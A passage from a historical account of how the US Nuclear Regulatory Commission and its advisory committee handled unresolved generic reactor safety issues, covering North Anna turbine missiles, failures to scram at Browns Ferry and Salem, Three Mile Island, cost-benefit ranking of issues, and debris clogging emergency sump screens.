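The staff had already made a version of this judgment before it began any generic study. According to the NRC, an issue entered the programme only after the staff had decided that it was safe enough for plants to keep running and for licensing to continue. This was a sensible way to keep urgent dangers out of a slow programme, but it meant that an issue's presence on the list was not evidence that waiting was safe, because the staff had assumed this when it listed the issue. The staff still had to give reasons for each plant that someone else could check.

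It was less certain who would check them. Under the agency's rules, a board could examine an uncontested issue only in "extraordinary circumstances", and the appeal board also had to use this power "sparingly". In the North Anna case, the appeal board said it had not looked further into the issues on which it was satisfied, both because of these limits and because no party had been there to help.

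The commissioners disagreed about how much this mattered. Peter Bradford wanted to delete the restrictive words and let a board act whenever it found a serious safety problem. John Ahearne doubted that the words had stopped anyone, and noted that another board had recently raised several questions of its own about the Monticello plant. He wanted to ask the boards how they understood the rule before changing it. The agency's lawyers knew of no case in which a board had found a serious issue and declined to consider it.

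Shields described a larger gap, which arose when nobody contested an operating licence. No licensing board was formed in those cases, so an issue postponed at the construction stage would not come before one again. He estimated that opponents contested about 70 percent of operating licences. In the rest, the public depended mostly on the staff and the committee, who had agreed to the postponement.

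### Section 210 and the list of seventeen

On 13 December 1977, three weeks after River Bend, Congress added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the law that had created the NRC. Congress required the agency to produce a plan for unresolved safety issues but did not tell it to stop licensing plants in the meantime.

The NRC sent its first response in January 1978, in a report numbered NUREG-0410. It listed 133 generic issues, far more than Congress had asked about, because it covered the staff's whole programme. The staff divided this work into four categories, which Major set out for the committee in 1980:

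| Category | What the staff thought of the task |
|---|---|
| A | Early completion could make the public significantly safer, or could have a significant effect on licensing |
| B | Important to safety, but less so than A or not needed as soon |
| C | Little direct effect on safety, but might improve understanding or the licensing process |
| D | Not worth any staff time or money |

The staff wrote descriptions and schedules only for category A, and categories B to D were mostly bare lists. A task could qualify for category A because it was holding up licences, even if the danger was small. Congress had asked about unresolved safety issues, but a list this broad did not show which ones they were.

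The staff therefore adopted a narrower definition. An unresolved safety issue had to affect a number of plants, raise important questions about whether existing safety requirements were good enough, and still lack a final resolution from the agency. It also had to involve "conditions not likely to be acceptable over the lifetime of the plants affected".

This last condition separated problems that needed fixing from those that were only worth studying. It also described a plant that could run for now but probably not for forty years without some change. A problem too dangerous to leave for even one more year would need immediate action instead of being placed in the programme. In adopting this definition, the staff assumed that licensing could continue, but accepted that the problems probably could not be left unresolved indefinitely.

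In January 1979 the NRC published a list of seventeen unresolved safety issues in NUREG-0510. These corresponded to 22 staff tasks because some issues needed several. Damage to steam generator tubes, for example, had a separate task for each of the three manufacturers of pressurised-water reactors. The list also included shutdown failure, the toughness of vessel steel and interactions between systems. According to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, the 1979 report added three tasks to the original 41 in category A. They covered cracked pipes in boiling-water reactors, blocked intakes for emergency pumps and the loss of all alternating current.

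The list of seventeen issues was short enough for Congress to follow and for the staff to schedule in full. By July 1980 the staff considered five and a half of them resolved, counting the short-term part of its work on one type of boiling-water containment as the half. But the short list put category A tasks that were not on it at a disadvantage. When the NRC moved its resources after Three Mile Island, such a task could have nobody working on it despite having the staff's highest priority.

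For new standard designs, the agency later put more of the work on the applicant. In an appendix to the same register of issues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission quotes a rule that applicants for design approval must propose a technical resolution for each relevant unresolved safety issue and for generic issues of medium or high priority. Applicants use a version of the register that was current no more than six months before the application. The rule prevents applicants from leaving a known issue entirely to later research and stops the regulator from continuing to add issues during its review. It works best for a design that exists only on paper, because the applicant can still change it cheaply.

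### Turbine missiles at North Anna

The dispute over North Anna's turbines shows how hard it was to decide whether an explanation was good enough. If a turbine disc broke, it could throw pieces weighing two or three tons at a few hundred miles an hour, fast enough to go through six feet of reinforced concrete. The turbines at the utility, Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO), faced in an unfavourable direction. The staff was still studying the problem for all plants under A-37, a category A task.

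The staff's guidance called for the chance of a turbine damaging essential equipment to be less than one in ten million per year. As in the committee's 1976 account, that chance is the product of the probabilities of a break, a hit and serious damage. If a break occurs once in 10,000 years, as the committee estimated, the product of the other two probabilities must be less than one in 1,000.

In October 1977 the staff told the licensing board that the risk was low enough for North Anna to run until the study was finished. That judgement depended on a programme to inspect, test and maintain the turbines, and on VEPCO's promise to add any protection the study showed to be necessary. After the appeal board asked for a fuller explanation, the staff said that it now considered the matter resolved for North Anna and that its analysis did not depend on Task A-37.

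It thought its estimate was more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it, for three reasons. It had used the failure rate of older turbines, although newer ones had better steel and better protection against running too fast. It had also assumed that a broken disc would produce four pieces, more than in some real failures, and that every piece that hit an important structure would damage the equipment inside.

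The Union of Concerned Scientists disputed all of this in a reply brief in December 1978. Its case on the failure rate was good. Manufacturers had needed better steel to build larger turbines, and the larger size might cancel out the steel's benefit. In past failures at extreme speed, steam valves had not closed, which better speed sensors would not have fixed. Nobody had run the new turbines long enough to know whether they broke less often.

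The group's objection to the number of pieces was less convincing. It argued that a disc has a fixed amount of energy, so if it breaks into fewer pieces, each one hits harder. That is correct, but the staff had already assumed that every hit caused damage, so the force of each hit mattered much less. The group's stronger point was that some discs had broken into more than four pieces.

The group accepted that the assumption about damage was somewhat cautious, but argued that nobody knew how cautious. This hardly mattered for the damage itself, because no assumption could be more pessimistic. But the staff was also relying on that caution to make up for uncertainty elsewhere. If turbines broke ten times as often as the staff assumed, its estimate would be too low unless one hit in ten or fewer caused serious damage. Measuring that share was part of the generic research, so the staff was relying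 on a result it did not yet have.

The group's best argument was that nothing in the explanation was specific to North Anna. Any plant could adopt an inspection programme, and the staff had used the same four reasons in its general guidance. If those reasons were enough, the staff could apply them to every plant and end the study. The staff could fairly have replied that one plant may pass a cautious test before researchers know the exact risk everywhere, but that reply requires cautious values for all three probabilities, and the one for turbine failure was in doubt.

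The staff's original claim was easier to defend. If the annual risk is one in a million, the total risk is three in a million over three years and forty in a million over forty, so a risk may be acceptable for a short time but not for the life of the plant. This argument only works if the study finishes reasonably soon. The committee listed turbine missiles as pending in 1972, and the work was still unfinished six years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff Response to UCS Request for Leave to File Reply Brief* shows that the staff tried to keep the group from filing a reply about the staff's change of position. The appeal board allowed the reply, but only on whether North Anna could be settled separately from the generic study.

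The appeal board held a public hearing from 18 to 20 June 1979 on turbine missiles and the settling of a pumphouse at the plant, as VEPCO (1979) recounted in its proposed findings. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) of 7 April confirms that the board had raised both issues itself in ALAB-491. If it had considered only the issues that opponents contested, it would not have held a hearing on either.

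By then the question of how often turbines break had come up again. In February 1980, according to its order of 3 March, the board tentatively scheduled another hearing, this time on whether North Anna Unit 1 should keep running during new inquiries into cracked turbine discs and the energy of the missiles. Because the reactor was already operating, the board now had to decide whether the new doubts were serious enough to shut it down, rather than whether to let a plant start before the research was done.

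## Two items marked resolved that returned: shutdown failure and accident instruments

A licensing board could ask the staff why an open issue could wait, as the appeal board did over the turbines at North Anna. It had less reason to ask about an issue that the committee had marked resolved. Between 1979 and 1983, events at operating plants brought two such subjects back: the failure of a reactor to shut down, and the equipment for monitoring an accident and controlling the hydrogen it produces. The committee and the staff had agreed on what to do about each, but they had not made sure that plants did it or that it would be enough.

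### How an ordinary disturbance becomes dangerous

Engineers expect every plant to have disturbances, such as a turbine trip or a pump stopping, and call them anticipated transients. Many require a scram, the rapid insertion of the control rods. If the rods do not go in, the event is an anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS.

The worst disturbances cut the reactor off from its normal cooling, for example by closing the valves in the main steam lines. NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) describes what happens if the control rods then stay out of the core. The core keeps making far more heat than radioactive decay alone would, so pressure rises and may break the vessel or its pipes, or jam valves in the standby cooling systems. Those systems can cool the reactor only if it has shut down. Unless power and pressure fall within a few minutes, the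 water may drop below the top of the core and the fuel may melt.

Stephen Hanauer, then a member of the committee, had worried about part of this problem in 1966 and 1967. He wanted designers to separate the instruments that control a reactor from those that trigger a scram, because one fault in a shared instrument could both cause a disturbance and block the response. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that a fault of this kind had caused an accident at a test reactor in Idaho in 1958. E. P. Epler, the consultant who raised the wider problem with the committee in 1969, pointed out that a common-mode failure could disable the whole shutdown system.

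The staff asked the manufacturers to study the problem. The manufacturers replied that the chance of it happening was negligible, but that if it did, the pressure could break the vessel or the piping. From then on, people argued mainly about the probability.

### WASH-1270 and the first resolution

In September 1973 the AEC's staff published its position in the report WASH-1270. The staff wanted serious accidents of all kinds to happen less than once in a million reactor-years and allotted a tenth of that frequency to ATWS, which set the target at less than one unacceptable ATWS in ten million reactor-years.

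The staff argued that shutdown systems were needed so often, and there would be so many plants, that the systems had to be extraordinarily reliable. It did not claim that they were unreliable, but it doubted that anyone could achieve or prove the necessary reliability with a single system exposed to common-mode failures. Plants whose owners applied for permits after 1 October 1976 would therefore need a second shutdown system of a different kind. Plants with applications from early 1968 up to that date would need any changes required to survive an ATWS.

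The committee had agreed to this position in April 1973 and marked the item resolved the following February, but very little was settled in practice. The staff and the committee later dropped the second shutdown system for new plants. In 1975 the staff published reviews of each manufacturer's analysis, and the industry attacked the reviews as too conservative. In 1977 the staff started a new evaluation of all the evidence.

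By April 1978, ATWS had been on the committee's resolved list for four years. The staff nevertheless thought there was about a one in a hundred chance that an ATWS would melt a core somewhere in the country over the next three years, roughly the same as the chance from all other causes combined. That estimate already assumed that many plants would make changes by 1980 or 1981.

### What a clean record can prove

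The industry's best evidence was that shutdown systems almost always worked. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time a plant calls on it. If the trials are independent, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − p)^N. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/N

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, an engineer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A plant that tested its system every month would need 25,000 years to complete them. Counting ten real scrams a year as well would shorten this to about 13,600 years. A hundred plants pooling their monthly tests would still need 250 years.

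Even that result would have fallen well short of the target. In 1978 the staff relaxed the target to one unacceptable event in a million reactor-years, but it estimated that each plant had about six disturbances a year that would be serious without a scram. The shutdown system alone could meet the relaxed target only if it failed no more than once in six million demands. Proving that would take about 18 million trials without a failure.

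Light-water power plants had run for nearly 700 reactor-years, enough for about 8,400 monthly tests. Even if every test had succeeded, the tests would have shown only that the system failed less often than about once in 2,800 demands. The record was not enough to show either that the industry was right or that the systems were bad.

### The industry's case

In March 1977 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organisation, published an article called "ATWS—Impact of a Nonproblem". EPRI and the manufacturers had serious arguments. The Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 federal estimate of accident risks, had apparently found that ATWS contributed little to the total risk. The changes would also be expensive. The staff itself estimated costs of $1 million to $43 million per plant, although it generally put the benefits higher than the costs.

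The staff replied that the study had examined only two plants and that neither was typical on this point. The pressurised-water reactor would already have met the proposed requirements, but about half of Westinghouse's plants had a different design. The boiling-water reactor had an automatic system that tripped its recirculation pumps to reduce power, and many operating plants did not have one.

The two sides also estimated the reliability of the shutdown system from different records:

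| Estimate | Experience counted | Failures counted | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | About 110,000 scram demands, mostly in naval reactors | None | 1 in 77,000 |
| AEC staff, 1973 | About 1,600 reactor-years, including naval and other military reactors | 2 | 1 in 6,000 |
| NRC staff, 1978 | Nearly 700 reactor-years of light-water power reactors | 1 | 1 in 3,300 |

The 3/N rule gives about 1 in 37,000 for EPRI's record. The staff said EPRI's calculation contained a factor-of-two error. They also objected to the naval data, which were classified, so outsiders could not check them.

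The failure that EPRI left out happened in 1963 at Kahl, a German boiling-water reactor with an American shutdown system. Workers had replaced all the relays that start a scram, and the new ones passed their tests. But the manufacturer had moved to a new factory, which had not heated the relays' protective coating enough to cure it. After about two weeks of operation, warmth from the coils hardened the coating and stuck the contacts closed. Every relay came from the same factory and worked in the same way, so they all failed.

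EPRI excluded Kahl because the manufacturer had corrected the fault. NRC makes a good argument against this exclusion. If there were ten possible faults, each occurring once in 10,000 reactor-years, one of them would probably appear within the first thousand. Correcting it would leave the other nine, so the failure rate would fall by only a tenth. Kahl also shows a weakness in the 3/N calculation, since a test counts as a trial only for faults that it can detect.

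The manufacturers had a stronger argument about the rods and their drives. No failure had come close to stopping enough rods to matter. The staff thought that inserting about 20 percent of the rods would probably keep the pressure acceptable, and that 50 percent almost certainly would. A dangerous failure would require many mechanisms to stick within a short time, after passing their tests. Three manufacturers argued that any real weakness was therefore electrical, and that a second electrical trip system would be enough. The staff accepted that the drives might be better than the electrical parts, but could not quantify the difference.

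For planning purposes, it assumed one failure in about 33,000 demands. At six serious disturbances per reactor each year, that meant an ATWS about once in 5,000 reactor-years, or once every fifty years among a hundred plants.

### Browns Ferry 3

On 28 June 1980, operators were shutting down Browns Ferry 3, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama, for maintenance. At about 35 percent power they started a manual scram, but 76 of the 185 control rods failed to go fully in. It took four scrams over 14 minutes to insert all the rods.

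Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, explained the failure for the NRC. High-pressure water pushes each rod's piston from below, while the water above the piston escapes into a set of large pipes called the scram discharge volume. The east and west sides of the core had separate sets of pipes. Almost all the west rods went in normally, but the east rods stopped partway because their pipes were already nearly full of water.

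A full stroke pushes out about three-quarters of a gallon per rod, so the roughly 92 east rods needed about 70 gallons of space, plus room for water leaking past the seals. Lanik estimated that about 40 gallons were available. Some water drained away after each attempt, which let the rods move a little further on the next attempt.

The plant had sensors to scram the reactor before these pipes became too full, but the sensors were in a tank on the west side. Water from the east had to flow through about 150 feet of narrow, almost level pipe to reach the tank, which could drain faster than the water arrived. The east pipes could therefore fill while the tank stayed nearly empty. Investigators never learned why the water had collected, but they found that the sensors could fail to detect it even if nothing blocked the drains.

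More than half the rods had gone in and no disturbance had cut off the cooling, so this was not a full ATWS. But it undermined the claim that only an electrical fault could stop many rods at once. Okrent (1980), in *New Trends in Safety Design and Analysis*, wrote that the shutdown system was probably the system analysts had studied most with probabilistic methods. Analysts had long known that a full discharge volume could disable it. The Reactor Safety Study had considered this failure and dismissed it as very improbable. Lochbaum, in *Fission Stories #107*, gives the study's figure as less than one in ten million.

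One event is a good reason to doubt the analysis behind that figure, though it does not show how far off the figure was. Okrent wanted analysts to state their assumptions, look for errors that could reverse their conclusions, and submit their work to outside review. Detailed examination of the discharge pipes found serious design faults at existing plants, but only after the rods had failed to go in.

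### Salem and the 1984 rule

The NRC proposed an ATWS rule in November 1981 but had not yet adopted one when the automatic shutdown system failed twice at Salem 1, a pressurised-water reactor in New Jersey. Electromagnets hold the reactor's control rods above the core. Opening either of two circuit breakers cuts the current, and the rods fall in. On 22 February 1983, with the reactor at about 20 percent power, both breakers failed to open on an automatic signal. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, and nobody realised that the automatic system had failed. The plant restarted, and on 25 February, at 12 percent power, both breakers failed again. This time the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down by hand.

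The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to improper maintenance, which had worn the relays that receive the automatic signal. The low power made the events much less dangerous, and the plant suffered no damage. But according to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, an article from the NRC's office for operating experience, no American commercial plant had previously failed to scram automatically on a valid signal.

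A second breaker had not helped because workers had neglected both in the same way. The NRC's task force on Salem recommended a different kind of shutdown system for Westinghouse reactors as a main remedy. William Kerr, a member of the committee, asked how this would address a failure that the task force itself had blamed on poor maintenance and management. New equipment might not share a fault found in one type of breaker, but a plant that neglected its breakers could neglect the new equipment too.

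The final rule, 10 CFR 50.62, appeared on 26 June 1984 and required both better shutdown and ways to limit the harm if shutdown failed. Pressurised-water plants had to add equipment, independent of the normal trip system, to trip the turbine and start auxiliary feedwater. Combustion Engineering and Babcock and Wilcox plants also needed a second scram system, but Westinghouse plants did not. Boiling-water plants needed another way to trigger control rod insertion, an automatic trip of the recirculation pumps, and enough capacity to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons.

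With the rule, the NRC declared the issue resolved (NRC, *Item A-9*), more than ten years after the committee had first called it resolved.

Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the rule came too late and added little. The NRC had already ordered repairs after Browns Ferry and Salem. Plants also had fewer disturbances as their owners corrected faults, and scrams fell from about eight per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1992. The NRC judged the rule effective in a 2003 review, but Lochbaum thinks the agency credited the rule with these other improvements.

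He is probably right that the rule deserves only part of the credit. But a fourfold drop in scrams could not have been enough alone, since the staff had calculated that disturbances would have to fall by a factor of about 100. Boron injection can also help with a failure nobody has thought of, whereas repairs to breakers and drains dealt with faults that had already appeared. Lochbaum's complaint about the delay is harder to answer, because if the rule was necessary, plants already needed it in the 1970s.

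### What operators at Three Mile Island could not see

The committee had marked the issue of instruments to follow the course of an accident as resolved by early 1977, when it accepted the staff's Regulatory Guide 1.97. It kept a related item, instruments to detect severe fuel damage, on the pending list. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed after Three Mile Island, reported that as early as 1975 the NRC had considered requiring more accident instruments. The Atomic Industrial Forum objected, partly because the instruments would cover accidents more severe than plants had to be designed for, and its objection delayed the work.

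On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island Unit 2 opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system, as it should, and then failed to close. The valve was on top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls this pressure. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators concluded that it had closed, and water escaped for more than two hours.

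The operators also misread the water level. As pressure fell, water boiled elsewhere in the system and steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its level rose while the core was losing coolant. The operators had learned to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, so they cut the emergency injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some useful indicators were on the back of the control panel. Several instruments went off scale, and the printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind. Operators could read the pressure and temperature, which together meant that the cooling water was turning to steam, but no instrument showed this directly. They also could not see the full range of temperatures from the sensors in the core.

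### The hydrogen

Once the upper part of the core lost its water, the zirconium cladding reacted with steam:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The Kemeny Commission estimated that between 44 and 63 percent of the zirconium turned to oxide during the Three Mile Island accident. The reaction produced 1,000 to 1,300 pounds of hydrogen. The 1973 emergency cooling rule had limited the calculated amount of hydrogen to what 1 percent of the cladding would produce. During licensing, the utility and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not reach a significant concentration in the containment for weeks after a large pipe break. In the accident, enough collected within ten hours to burn. The burn raised the pressure in the containment by 28 pounds per square inch, but the containment held.

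The committee had raised both hydrogen in the containment and the possibility of an ATWS ten years earlier, in its July 1969 letter on this plant's construction permit. Hanauer, who signed that letter as chairman, testified in NRC's *Deposition of Stephen H. Hanauer* (1979) that the hydrogen in the containment had behaved "almost precisely as predicted in 1969". The committee had not foreseen the hydrogen bubble that formed inside the reactor's cooling system. That bubble caused much of the alarm over the following weekend, when some NRC officials wrongly believed it might explode.

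The committee had therefore identified the right hazard, but had closed the item in 1972 on an assumption that did not account for operators turning down the cooling.

### What the open items caused

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency injection on, even with the valve stuck open. It blamed the operators' poor training and confusing procedures, and the companies and regulators responsible for both. None of the generic items was the direct cause.

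The control rods went in during the accident at Three Mile Island, so shutdown failure played no part in it. The Kemeny Commission mentioned shutdown failure (ATWS) only as an example of how long the NRC left generic problems unresolved. The hydrogen resulted from damage to the core, so better hydrogen control might have prevented the burn in the containment but would not have saved the fuel. The old assumption about hydrogen still mattered, because it left the people managing the accident unprepared for so much gas.

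The missing temperature readings did add to the confusion when operators tried to reduce the pressure quickly. With a fuller display, they might have realized sooner that the core was in trouble, but it would not have corrected the misleading valve light. A second valve could block the same line, and the NRC used the presence of each valve as the reason not to class the other as "safety-related", a label that brought stricter review.

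The most useful warnings were about operators. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators interfered with the emergency injection. The plant was at only 9 percent power, and someone closed the line after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority separately analysed how the pressuriser could mislead operators, and his work reached the manufacturer, the NRC and the committee. None of the three alerted the utilities before the accident.

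One generic item came closer to the problem. In 1976, while reviewing the plant's operating licence, the committee recommended further study of possible accidents, including improbable ones, before the plant began commercial operation. The staff classed this as a generic issue, and the plant received its licence two years later with the issue unresolved. A study might have examined a small leak from the top of the pressuriser, but nobody can know whether that would have changed what the operators did.

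### The Kemeny Commission's criticism and the committee's reply

The Kemeny Commission accepted that a plant could be licensed before the NRC resolved a generic issue, if the agency had a strict procedure for resolving it in good time. It found no such procedure, and thought the label "generic" could become a convenient reason to put off a difficult decision. The history of ATWS supports this, although part of that delay came from a real disagreement over evidence, which more years of operation could not quickly settle.

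The Kemeny Commission described the advisory committee as the only body independent of the NRC's staff that regularly reviewed safety questions. But the committee's part-time members had so few assistants that they relied on that same staff to follow up their concerns. They also tended to concentrate on their own specialities, which fragmented the reviews. The Kemeny Commission wanted to give the committee more staff and end its duty to review every application. It also proposed letting the committee join licensing hearings as a party and start a rulemaking on any generic issue it identified.

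In its first reply, a letter of 10 December titled *Recommendations of President's Commission Regarding ACRS Activities* (Carbon, 1979), the committee agreed that it needed a stronger role but warned against measures that might endanger its independence. It wanted to study alternatives before endorsing some of the recommendations. The next day, in a letter to the NRC, the committee admitted that its ways of passing on recommendations and questions had been "deficient in some respects".

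ACRS (1980) answered point by point on 15 January. It asked for ten more senior staff and agreed that it should be able to skip some applications. Because its advice was collective, it refused to become a party to hearings and did not want its members to testify. It had given the same reason in the emergency cooling case. It suggested instead that Congress require licensing boards to treat its recommendations as substantive issues. On generic issues, it said the NRC should routinely start a rulemaking when the committee recommended one.

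That last suggestion would have left the decision with the agency. The committee had reason to want something firmer, since it complained in the same letter that the NRC had not followed up some of its recommendations adequately or on time. It asked the NRC to adopt a specific procedure for handling the committee's advice and explaining what the agency had done about it.

According to ACRS (1980), a letter of 12 March, the NRC's own Special Inquiry Group had also complained that the committee's letters were cryptic and that licensing boards did not have to pay attention to the recommendations in them. Bazelon had made much the same complaint about the Midland letter in 1976.

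### Other generic issues after the accident

The accident quickly led the NRC to turn some old advice into requirements. In a letter to plant owners, NRC (1979) required instruments to measure pressure, water level and hydrogen in the containment. The staff had developed this requirement during the committee's review of the accident's lessons. Owners also had to install remotely operated vents to release gas from the reactor's cooling system. But the agency delayed proposed rules on filling some containments with inert gas and on equipment to remove hydrogen.

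Issues that resembled the Three Mile Island accident received more attention. In 1974 the committee had asked for more work on interactions between systems, such as a failure in ordinary equipment that disables a safety system. Okrent says the staff gave this low priority until the accident. Jesse Ebersole, another committee member, had spent years arguing for more reliable ways to remove heat after shutdown, and the staff now took up that subject too. Other generic work had to wait for the agency's action plan.

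The accident also gave the NRC reason to look again at the Rancho Seco event of 1978, which had raised the question of thermal shock. A failed power supply there had left operators without reliable readings from many instruments for 75 minutes. The manufacturer recommended limited steps but did not change the basic design. Operators lost a large block of information at Oconee in November 1979 and again at Crystal River in February 1980, each time while they needed it to recover from the same failure. The NRC and an industry safety centre recommended fairly major changes only after these two events. In August 1980 the committee asked the NRC to make the reliability of control systems, including the information they give operators, an unresolved safety issue.

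## Ranking generic issues after 1981, and the case of blocked sump screens

When the committee gave up its list in March 1981, the NRC staff already had more generic issues than it could work on. The accident at Three Mile Island had added a long action plan to the older tasks. Until then, the committee and the staff had graded issues by judgement, but the staff now tried to rank them by estimating how much harm each fix would prevent and what it would cost.

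### From a proposal to a changed plant

From 1983 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its evaluations in a register called *NUREG-0933*. The NRC divides the entries into seven groups, which include the Three Mile Island tasks, the older tasks in categories A to D, and issues that arose from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Many of the Three Mile Island tasks concern the number of operators a plant needs, their training, the correctness of the plant's procedures, and the information operators get in the control room. After Chernobyl the staff saw no need for immediate changes to the agency's rules on reactor design.

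The staff did not rank issues that were mainly about licensing procedure or environmental protection, so the new ranks were a better guide to safety than the old category A.

An issue began as a proposal, which the staff evaluated and ranked. If it ranked high enough, engineers worked out a resolution, which might be a new rule, a guide, a letter to plant owners or a reasoned decision to do nothing. If plants had to change, the agency required the changes, owners made them and inspectors checked the work. Like the committee, the staff called an issue "resolved" before plants had changed, but the staff's programme at least included the later steps.

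The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, often made it hard to turn a resolution into a requirement. Before the NRC imposes a new requirement on an existing plant, it must normally show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. It does not have to show this if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or to bring the plant into compliance with a rule that already applies to it.

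Owners had good reasons to want this protection. They had built plants to designs the agency had approved, and a staff that could add requirements freely had little reason to consider the expense. But the rule also requires the regulator to prove its case, which is difficult for a problem nobody has yet studied.

### Setting benefit against cost

The staff's basic calculation was:

S = (N × T × ΔF × D) / C

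N is the number of plants with the problem, and T is the average number of years they have left to run. ΔF is how much a fix would reduce the yearly frequency of a serious accident at each plant. D is the total dose such an accident would give the public, summed over everyone exposed and measured in person-rem. C is the total cost of the fix.

Suppose 50 plants have a problem and an average of 25 years left. A fix would cut the chance of a serious accident at each plant by one in 100,000 per year, and such an accident would cause a dose of a million person-rem. The fix would then prevent an expected 0.0125 accidents, or 12,500 person-rem. If it cost $10 million for all 50 plants, that would be $800 for each person-rem avoided. For many years the NRC treated $1,000 as a reasonable price, so this fix would be worth making.

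The result depends heavily on ΔF, which is usually the least certain number. If the real reduction is one in a million, the cost rises to $8,000 per person-rem and the same fix looks wasteful. For example, an analyst who relied on the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for a full discharge volume would have ranked that problem very low before it happened at Browns Ferry.

The staff knew that its estimates were rough. It ranked issues as high, medium, low or drop, and according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission it considered uncertainties and other factors as well as the risk and the ratio of risk to cost. The staff needed this room for judgement, but it meant that two careful people could still rank an issue differently.

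Delay also affects the calculation. If the staff in the example took 20 years to reach a decision, the plants would have only five years left. The fix would then prevent 2,500 person-rem and cost $4,000 for each one, so it would no longer be worthwhile even though the danger had not changed. A licence renewal has the opposite effect, because adding 20 years to T makes old fixes worth reconsidering.

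The ranks also mattered for plants not yet built, because applicants for approval of a new standard design had to address the issues ranked medium or high. But a rank that reflected the cost of rebuilding old plants could be a poor guide to what a new plant should include.

The NRC stopped ranking issues after 1999 and treated every issue that passed its screening as highly significant. In 2015 it reduced the process to three stages: screening, assessment, and implementation by the office that regulates the plants. The simpler process spared the staff from keeping a long list of medium- and low-priority issues that nobody was likely to work on. But screening now mattered more, since an issue was either in the programme or out of it.

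### How debris can starve a pump

The first item on the committee's 1972 list was water pressure at the intakes of emergency pumps. From the start, the committee marked it as resolved, but the NRC was still working on a version of the same problem in 2019.

After a pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, the emergency pumps first draw on a storage tank. When the tank runs low, they switch to the spilled water, which collects in a pit called the sump at the bottom of the containment. Screens over the sump keep out debris. The jet from the broken pipe can tear insulation off other pipes and strip paint from walls, and the water carries this material to the screens. The NRC explains that the debris may block the flow enough to stop the pumps from working. Some of it may also pass through the screens and affect valves, pumps or the fuel.

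A pump needs a certain pressure at its intake, or the water there boils and the pump loses flow. Engineers express the available pressure as the height of a column of water, which they call net positive suction head:

available head = (P − Pᵥ)/(ρg) + h − losses

P is the pressure in the containment, Pᵥ is the pressure at which the water would boil at its current temperature, ρ is the density of the water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and h is the height of the water above the pump. The losses come from friction in the pipes and from any debris on the screen.

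If the sump water is just at its boiling point, P and Pᵥ cancel and the pump depends only on the height of the water above it. As an illustration, a pump 20 feet below the water surface that loses 3 feet to friction and needs 14 feet to run properly has 3 feet to spare. A layer of debris that uses up more than 3 feet will disable it, so a screen can cause trouble without being completely blocked. A second pump that draws from the same water may fail for the same reason, so this is also a common-mode failure.

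Fibres make the problem worse because they form a mat on the screen, which catches fine particles that would otherwise pass through. A small amount of fibre with the right mixture of dust and paint can therefore resist the flow more than a larger amount of clean fibre.

### Closed in 1985, back by 1996

The safety guide that closed the original item could specify how to account for water height and pipe friction, but the calculation also required knowing how much debris would reach the screen.

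The NRC took up debris as task A-43 and made it an unresolved safety issue in January 1979. According to NRC's *Issue 191*, the staff presented its resolution to the commissioners in October 1985. The NRC revised its review plan and its guide on water sources for long-term cooling, and sent a generic letter explaining how debris might block the screens. It did not order the owners of existing plants to replace their screens.

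In July 1992 a relief valve at Barsebäck 2, a Swedish boiling-water reactor, opened while the plant was starting up. The escaping steam blew mineral wool insulation off nearby pipes, and in little more than an hour the wool had clogged strainers on the intakes of emergency pumps. The reactor was not in serious danger, and operators cleared the strainers by reversing the flow. But the strainers had clogged much sooner than designers expected, even though no large pipe had broken.

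The NRC dealt with American boiling-water reactors first. It issued a bulletin in 1995 about the unexpected clogging of a pump strainer and another in 1996 about debris in general. It finished reviewing the owners' responses in 2001. Research for this work showed that strainers could fail in ways the staff had not considered when it closed A-43. Operating experience had also shown that old paint in containments could come loose. In December 1995 the agency's reactor office asked its research office for more work, which led to Generic Safety Issue 191 on the sumps of pressurised-water reactors.

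In September 1996 the staff classed the new issue as "nearly-resolved" because an action plan existed, and a 1998 summary gave it a high priority. The issue then took more than two decades to resolve. The staff had treated a plan as almost a resolution, much as the committee had closed the 1972 item by accepting a guide as a resolution. A plan shows that someone intends to work on a problem, but it is very weak evidence of how long the work will take.

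### What the tests found

The research office finished a first set of calculations in July 2001. They covered 69 cases that represented the country's pressurised-water reactors but did not match each one exactly. The results indicated that a significant amount of debris could collect on the screens. The staff concluded that the danger was credible for American plants in general, but that only a detailed study could show whether a particular plant had the problem.

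The committee agreed in September 2001, and the research office passed the issue to the office that regulates plants. The staff continued to brief the committee on the technical work. The committee had shared responsibility for closing the item too early in 1972, but this time it supported the finding that every plant needed its own evaluation. The agency still took almost two years to make any request of the plant owners.

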